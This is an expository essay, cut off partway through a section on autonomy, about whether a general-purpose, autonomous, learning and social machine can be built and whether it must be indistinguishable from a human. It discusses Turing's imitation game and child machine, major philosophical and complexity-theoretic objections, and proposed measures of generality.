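# Can a general-purpose, autonomous, learning and social machine be built, and must it be indistinguishable from a human?

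## The question and the terms in it

Artificial intelligence researchers have long wanted a machine that can do many kinds of work, operate unsupervised, keep learning and deal with people. Whether and when anyone can build such a machine is a separate question from whether it would have to pass for a human to count as intelligent or be useful. People often treat the two questions as one, largely because both go back to the same paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

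Imagine an assistant that works for a couple who run a small bookkeeping business from home. It has a wheeled body with arms for kitchen work and laundry, and it can also use the office computer. On Monday morning one of the owners tells it to send out the quarterly invoices and to have the kitchen clean before a client arrives at three. It works out the steps, carries them out, and calls the client when a figure looks wrong. Over some months it learns that one owner wants every invoice checked twice and that the other can't stand noise before nine, though nobody programmed this into it. When the client on the phone asks who is speaking, it says it is a machine.

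This assistant meets every requirement in the first part of the question but fails the second part when it says that it is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes nearly the same case, in which a machine refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend, so the question "Are you a machine?" would expose it at once. Admitting that it is a machine doesn't make the assistant's bookkeeping any worse. The job doesn't obviously require even the ability to pass for human, although someone might argue that this ability is what counts and that the assistant has it because it could pass if it lied. An assistant that spoke in stiff, formal sentences and added up a year's receipts in a second would produce the same invoices, and people would recognize it as a machine without asking. Anyone who holds that the machine must pass for human therefore needs a further argument,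 about what intelligence is or about what makes a machine useful.

### Possible, buildable, and by when

"It can be done" may mean that such a machine is possible in principle: nothing in physics, mathematics or the nature of minds rules it out. It may mean that engineers can build one with methods they have or can foresee. Or it may mean that one will exist by a given date. Different evidence bears on each claim. A missed forecast shows little except that the forecaster was wrong about the timing. Proof that present training methods can't produce a machine that keeps learning would weaken the second claim but not the first. Only a sound argument that such a machine is impossible in principle would refute all three.

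Turing separated the question of whether such a machine is possible in principle from the question of whether anyone will build it. In his 1950 paper, he asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well at a certain game, regardless of what the computers of the day could do. Much later in the paper, he made the engineering claim that the problem is "mainly one of programming", and he gave his date, about fifty years off, as a separate statement of belief. He was more careful still in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, printed in Gonçalves (2024), *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. He told Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what brains and machines can do will fail, but added that the storage needed is "possibly more than we shall ever have", or that people may have the storage and never find the right program.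 He was confident that the machine is possible in principle, but had real doubt about whether anyone would ever build it.

Current researchers separate the claims in different ways. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI models still cannot learn as humans do, and set out a roadmap for a different design that might. They doubt the usual way of building the machine rather than the possibility of building it.

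### What the words mean

A general-purpose machine can do many different kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically built it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts such systems with ones specialised for a single function or domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow. The Safety Report counts even some programs that predict the structure of proteins as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine can be general-purpose while falling well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The couple's assistant needs to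 handle tasks in a house and an office, but not tasks such as proving theorems.

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out the steps of a task without a person directing them, but it need not choose its own ultimate goals. At the top of the five-level scale in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), the user only specifies the task, as the owner did on Monday morning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, because developers can make the same underlying model consult its user constantly or hardly at all. If the owners told the assistant to ask before sending any email, it would become less autonomous and no less capable. Conversely, switching off a machine's confirmations makes it more autonomous even if it then does the task badly. *What is an intelligent system?* therefore also grades autonomy by the variety of situations in which the system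 still performs well enough.

Learning on its own means improving through experience after the machine has gone into service, while keeping the skills it already had. Researchers call this continual learning. It is easy to confuse with in-context learning, a weaker ability in which the model adapts to its current input but does not itself change. For example, the assistant will follow a page of notes on the owners' habits only while the page is in its input. Dupoux and colleagues hold that AI models in service learn "essentially nothing", because human experts do the learning for them by collecting new data and building a new model. They contrast this with a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, watch another child play with it, follow a parent's instructions, or just daydream about it. Their term "autonomous learning" includes that choice of how to learn, so it is a stricter standard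 than continual learning.

Social interaction, as a requirement on a machine, is the ability to follow what people mean, notice what they want and respond in a way that suits them. In *Child machines*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the "social intelligence" that a therapeutic robot may need as the ability to identify and respond to its clients' needs and desires. This does not require a human face or a made-up childhood. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. The assistant meets this requirement well if it keeps quiet before nine and can tell an annoyed client from a confused one.

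A machine is indistinguishable from a human if a judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The term is definite only when the judge, the channel of communication and the time allowed are specified, because a two-minute text chat with a customer is a very different test from a month sharing a house with a psychologist. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the common short version of Turing's test, which is less exact than his own rules. In this version, a machine passes when its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's.

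### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. At first, all the players are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C) of either sex, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must decide which one is the man. The answers are typed so that the interrogator can't recognize the players by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth.

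Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator will now decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, points out that the opening game sets the score the machine has to match, a purpose readers tend to miss. If interrogators are wrong in 40 of 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine that misleads them in 40 of 100 has done as well as the man, and nobody had to pick a pass mark in advance.

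The machine is allowed to lie, so it can deny being a computer and fake human weaknesses. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34957 to 70764 waits about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is 100 too low. The honest assistant would deliberately lose this game by declining to play it.

Turing's paper is less clear than popular accounts suggest about whom the machine should impersonate. The machine first replaces the man in a game against a woman, but a few pages later the other player is a man, and Gonçalves counts four different pairings across the paper. Copeland and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both favour the simple reading, in which the machine poses as a human and the other player is a human of either sex. Turing's other texts support this reading. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) discusses a 1948 version that used chess, where the players'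 sex hardly matters. In the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator. Its members judge a number of times, sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of them. When asked in the broadcast what questions the judges could put to the machine, Turing said "Anything", as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

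Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment, not a practical exam. On this reading, Turing changes the pairings to see how different conditions affect one's idea of thinking. The 1950 paper gives some support, since it doesn't fix the number of interrogators or games. The jury and repeated trials of 1952 fit the reading less well, as does Turing's remark that the only really satisfactory support for his prediction for the end of the century would come from waiting and doing the experiment.

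### The child machine

The last part of the 1950 paper discusses how to build a machine that could play the imitation game well. Turing guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". (At that rate, sixty people working every day would write roughly 1.1 billion digits in fifty years.) Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it.

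Turing hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build a simple machine, try to teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds a weakness can look for the cause. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The experimenter would design the machine to be less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing noted that if the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher also needs some kind of language.

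Turing tried to educate a machine. No suitable computer was available, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written rules with paper, pencil and rubber. Proudfoot reports that Turing found the result "disappointing" and the learning very slow. She also explains that the education was meant to give the machine discipline, the ability to follow instructions, and then initiative, the ability to try out new combinations of its routines and make its own choices.

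This proposal already covers most of the first part of the question, since it describes a machine that learns from experience, communicates with its teacher and ends up working without one. Turing tied it closely to the game, because a machine that had learned by being taught would make humanlike mistakes without special coaching. In a lecture of about 1951 that Gonçalves quotes, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange the machine's experiences so that it grew into a form fixed in advance. But the child machine and the game are separable proposals. The couple's assistant is in effect an educated child machine that nobody enters in the game, and Turing conceded in passing that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's. A team could also win the game with a program that never learns anything afterwards.

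### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

Engineers building the assistant today would very likely start from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

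Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, for instance of whether a piece of code works. The principle is the one Turing tried on the paper machine. Dupoux and colleagues give its general form, which is to find the policy π that maximises

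J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The policy is the rule the learner uses to pick an action aₜ when the world is in state sₜ, and r is the reward for that action. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen. The learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time. Writing down an r that captures what people want is often the hard part.

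A language model alone only produces text, so it has to become an agent to send the invoices. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the word "agent". OpenAI defines agents mainly by their ability to accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, and Anthropic mainly by the model's control over its own process and use of tools. Here, an agent is a model that acts through tools or a body, sees the results and decides what to do next. Extra software, called scaffolding, connects the model to those tools. The model writes a command to open the ledger, and the scaffolding runs it and returns the contents as new input. When the model finds a figure that doesn't add up, it writes another command to ring the client. This loop can run all morning without changing the model's weights, so the assistant will have learned nothing from Monday's invoices when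 it starts on Tuesday, unless the scaffolding keeps notes or someone trains the model again.

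## Whether such a machine is possible in principle

The usual argument that such a machine is possible starts from people, who already do everything the machine would have to do.

1. People do many kinds of work, act without supervision, keep learning and deal with one another.
2. When people do these things, a physical system does them, namely a body with a brain.
3. Whatever a physical system does in this respect, people could in principle build another physical system to do.

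If all three premises hold, a machine could do these things too, whether or not it could pass for human.

The premise about what people do is true but easy to overstate, because nobody does every job. The owners of the bookkeeping business needed years of schooling, and they still rely on software, reference books and an accountant they can ring when the rules change. The premise therefore supports the possibility of a machine about as general as one trained person with tools and colleagues. The claim that a machine could outdo every specialist needs a further argument.

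The premise that a physical system does the thinking would be false if thinking required an immortal soul. Turing considered the objection that God gives souls to people but not to machines. He replied that this restricts God's omnipotence, since God could presumably give a soul to a machine that was fit for one. A believer who accepts this reply can reject the premise and still conclude that such a machine is possible. Some of the firmest recent critics accept the premise. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible, yet they describe their position as a version of strict materialism. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues even grant, for the sake of argument, that human cognition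 is a form of computation.

Most of the dispute is about what counts as building. If having children counts, the answer is trivially yes. Turing ruled out "men born in the usual manner", and thought that growing a person from a single skin cell wouldn't count as constructing a thinking machine either. He allowed only digital computers, and defended the restriction by pointing out that they are universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed they can imitate any machine that jumps between definite states. For example, a short table can fully describe a wheel that clicks round through three positions and lights a lamp in one of them, and a computer that holds the table can imitate the wheel.

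Turing granted that a brain doesn't jump between definite states, and that a small difference in the size of a nerve impulse may change what happens next. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer can't predict exactly which value the analyser will give for π, but it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. A questioner would then have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. Similarly, the couple's assistant only has to do something that a competent bookkeeper might do, not predict what a particular bookkeeper would have done on Monday morning.

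In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the much stronger principle that a universal computer (a quantum one, in the strict version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, but the premise that the machine can be built could be true even if Deutsch's principle is false. If brains turned out to use some process that no computer can reproduce, Turing would have been wrong about digital computers, but engineers might still build a device that used the same process.

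None of this proves that such a machine is possible. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and spent much of his paper on other people's objections. Several of the best-known objections came later.

### Gödel, Searle and Dreyfus

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems) strong enough for simple arithmetic contains sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that machines cannot match the human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes him as writing that such a system contains formulae it cannot prove "but which we can see to be true".

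Suppose someone tells a mathematician that her mathematical ability is just the output of a machine. The machine follows fixed rules, so the theorems it can produce are those of some formal system F. Gödel's method gives a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F is consistent, it can't prove G(F), so G(F) is true. The mathematician has just seen that G(F) is true, but the machine can't prove it, so she isn't that machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version that adds the assumption "I am F" to F and runs the argument on the larger system.

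The mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can normally prove that much as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, she must also know that F is consistent, and nobody can simply see that about a system complicated enough to describe a person's mathematical ability. Turing had already replied to an objection of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that its supporters assert without proof that the human intellect has no such limits, and that someone who catches out one machine hasn't beaten all machines, because a different machine might answer that question correctly. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that machines fall short on one peculiar kind of mathematical sentence. The assistant doesn't encounter such sentences in its invoices, and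 AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), raises a different issue, whether running a program is enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he matches the shapes against his rules, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, since the man runs the program and understands neither the questions nor the answers.

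Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. Others propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, but Searle answered that the camera's signals would only give the man more symbols to shuffle. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but whether such a machine can be built doesn't depend on this, because Searle stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle also thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. If he is right, the assistant may send the invoices and calm an annoyed client without understanding a word.

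Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did doubt that a machine could perform as people do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A driver, a cook or a chess master sees what the situation calls for, and this know-how comes from having a body and from long practice in dealing with the physical world. AI researchers of the time were trying to write human knowledge down as explicit facts and rules, and Dreyfus thought they would never finish. Turing had discussed an earlier version of this objection. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both lights show at once. Turing agreed that no list of rules could cover every case. He denied that this makes people any less mechanical, because the laws of nature that govern a driver's body differ from the rules a driver can state.

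Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well. It has less force against neural networks, which learn skills from examples without anyone stating the rules, and Dreyfus took them more seriously. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. That is a demanding requirement for a machine that must generalise exactly as people do, but it doesn't show that nobody could build one. The couple would also accept an assistant that generalised differently, as long as it generalised well.

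### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never acquire know-how of this kind, because no relevant training data could exist. This is part of their broader argument about what computers can model. Computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence is produced by a complex system, a person embedded in natural and social surroundings. Such a system never settles into equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no stable set of possible states. Mathematics can model it only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program will ever reproduce its behaviour.

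The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run of it gives the same averages as many runs side by side. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $1,000, that player has about $5 left after 100 rounds, while the average over all possible players is above $130,000. The average is therefore a very poor prediction of what will happen to one player.

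Machine learning has a similar weakness. A learning algorithm looks for a function f with a small average error on its n training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. This average is a good guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always breaks this condition. Next year the couple's clients may ask about a tax that doesn't exist yet.

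Supporters of neural networks sometimes cite theorems from around 1989 showing that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorems assume a fixed function and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Simulating a brain would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them, which nobody can measure.

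These are obstacles to obtaining a model. Landgrebe and Smith are really denying that anyone will ever build the machine, and they say this is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. "Mathematically impossible" is therefore a stronger label than their argument supports.

Training on past cases doesn't guarantee success on new ones, but that doesn't prove a machine would fail, and people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so coping with a changing world evidently doesn't require one. They reply that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, and cite the damage that intoxication does. That shows how brains fail when disturbed, but leaves open whether a different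 design could do the same work.

Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material. The recent proofs of open mathematical problems count against it, since nobody had the proofs to train on. They spend much of their paper criticizing benchmark scores. For instance, an OpenAI audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 coding problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. But they concede that bad benchmarks don't show that the ability is missing.

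### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues, who work mainly in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, use a mathematical proof to argue that human-like AI is possible in principle but that nobody can feasibly make it by having a machine learn from human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something b that a person might do in it. Strings of binary digits encode both, and n is the number of digits in a situation, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

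Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

and she needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Suppose a person might do any of 4 things out of a possible 16. A random choice would be human-like a quarter of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task as easy as they can in other ways. The data contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They assume that a computation produces human behaviour, so a suitable algorithm must exist, and it may run fast once she has it. Only the search for it can be slow. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A search time that grows as n² quadruples when n doubles, while one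 that grows as 2ⁿ doubles with each extra digit.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. A source produces pairs, each with an n-digit string x and a single digit y. Either some efficient program of at most k digits predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. Anyone with a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, as follows.

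1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. A random choice is now right half the time.
2. Run the fast learning method on samples from the source, many times over.
3. Test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will sometimes find one that beats chance, and repeating it enough times makes this very likely. If no program beats chance, the tests will almost certainly show this. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so no such method exists under the standard assumption that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, solves NP-hard problems. Van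 Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) traces the error in the proof to the step where x and y replace situations and human behaviour. In the informal account, D stands for human behaviour, which is all Dr. Ingenia has to learn from. In the proof, D can be almost any distribution, so the learning method has to cope with whatever Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Some distributions were already known to be unlearnable, but human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

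Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Since nothing in the proof depends on people, the same argument would "prove" that it is infeasible to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though neural networks have done this well since 2012. The argument would even "prove" that it is infeasible to learn to sort pictures by whether they are darker or lighter than a given brightness.

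One possible defence is that the proof does restrict D to distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy replies that these still include strings of words that no person would ever produce. Another possible defence is that human behaviour may contain unlearnable parts. For example, someone might encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so a machine that failed at this would be no worse than a human. Guerzhoy also points out that real learning methods have built-in biases towards some patterns. Biases that suit photographs made ImageNet manageable, and nobody has proved that there are no biases that suit human behaviour. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have done so.

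His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, repeats the theorem as an established result without answering his objection. Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that existing AI systems fail even the low standard of beating chance, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Chatbots that have passed Turing tests seem to contradict this, because their replies are human-like far more often than random strings of letters would be. Their success in short chats may not carry over to more complicated situations, since the theorem is about how difficulty grows with n. But the theorem doesn't specify the point at which situations become too complicated, and the couple's house and office might fall well short of it.

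### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without any human behaviour to copy, so there is at least one route to intelligence other than imitating humans. Many writers have taken this as a sign that engineers will produce intelligence too. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people achieved it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without miracles, people can probably do so before long.

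Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't obviously show that it evolves easily, because only beings who have evolved intelligence can make the observation. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or takes such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who wonders about it will find that it evolved on their own planet.

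How much it does show depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. On a rival view, your existence is already evidence that there are many people. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

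The rival view, when applied to evolution, multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable. The random-pick view gives no such boost, so its supporters need evidence that doesn't come from humanity's own ancestry. Octopuses provide some, because they also evolved memory, tool use and visual communication, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. This makes it less likely that those abilities need extraordinary luck to evolve. But the nervous system evolved only once, so it may still have needed such luck, and so may the last steps to human-level intelligence.

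The caveat doesn't affect whether such a machine is possible in principle, because one success, however lucky, shows that a thing can happen. It does matter to engineers, who need to know how long a search they face. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest computer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶, and they judged that even another century of steady improvement wouldn't be enough to reach the required speed. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as contests between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would cut the requirement by 5 powers of ten or by 25.

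### Cost and date

Turing claimed that one computer can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart", which sets aside the resources a builder would need. A machine can be possible in principle but impossible to build, and van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread". For example, a machine that answers every typed message by looking it up in a complete table is logically possible, but nobody will ever build one. With 30 characters to choose from, messages of just 100 characters would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

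The couple's assistant needn't resemble that table, since a brain does comparable work and fits inside a skull. But we can't infer from the brain what resources we would need to build a machine that matches it, or how long that would take. Turing's program of about a billion binary digits would fit on any modern phone, while retracing evolution could take more computing power than anyone can foresee. Either estimate is compatible with all three premises, so someone who accepts them could expect the assistant next year or never.

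## What general-purpose and autonomous mean, and how far software agents go

Existing software can do part of the assistant's office work. Whether that makes it general-purpose or autonomous depends on the measure used, and researchers have proposed measures that can rank the same machine very differently.

### Measures of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, whether or not it resembles a person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent π by the formula

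Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent or an office. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra digit halves an environment's weight. If chess needed ten more digits than noughts and crosses, playing noughts and crosses well would count 1,024 times as much as playing chess well.

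Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights would suit the couple badly, because their house would take a very long program to describe and so would add almost nothing to the assistant's score. The formula is also hard to turn into a test, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the value without ever finishing.

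The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other a billion, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

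Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that most people find easy and that a program can't solve from memory. In ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version, the player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. OpenAI raised its GPT-5.6 model's score on this test by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could compact old material to save space. The score therefore depends partly on the software around the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also warns that such a test may measure a knack for one class of puzzle.

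"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returns to performance as a central criterion. It classifies systems in a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a Competent general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert one at the 90th and a Virtuoso one at the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is Virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, Emerging. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two columns make generality all or nothing, and propose five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues do not require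 physical skills. Lassiter and Bent explain that such skills make a system more general but are not necessary for generality, so the couple's assistant could lose its arms and still rank highly.

The most detailed of these measures is a profile of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. It takes ten abilities from a well-established psychological theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

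| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The measures would give different results for a hypothetical program that gets full marks for everything except storing long-term memories, where it gets zero. The program outperforms 99% of skilled adults on most tasks, but it learned to do so from far more text than anyone could read, and every morning it has forgotten what the couple told it the day before.

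Hendrycks and colleagues would give this machine 90 points out of 100. In the "Levels of AGI" grid it might count as a Virtuoso general system, because "most tasks" leaves room for some failures. It would rate much lower under Chollet's definition, because it needed so much experience to acquire its skills. Nobody could calculate its score on Legg and Hutter's formula, but the missing memory might lower it a lot. The formula gives the most weight to environments that short programs can describe, and a very short program can describe one that rewards an agent for remembering something it saw long ago.

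Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason, and doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions counts as generally intelligent. The couple would probably agree if they had to explain in every session that one of them can't stand noise before nine. The separate rows of the profile are more useful to them than any total, because they show which part of the job will go wrong. The profile still depends on the quality of the tests behind each row. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to "Levels of AGI", argues that existing tests don't cover the whole range of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

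### Three senses of autonomy

People call a machine autonomous when it runs unattended, chooses the means to an end, or chooses its own ends. A machine can do one of these without the others.

A thermostat runs unattended for years but chooses almost nothing. It can only turn the heating on or off according to a rule, and the people in the house set the temperature.

A rover on Mars has to choose some of the means to its goals because a radio signal from Earth takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, too long for anyone to steer it around a rock. Scientists decide which destinations are worth visiting, and the rover's software uses its camera images to find a safe path.

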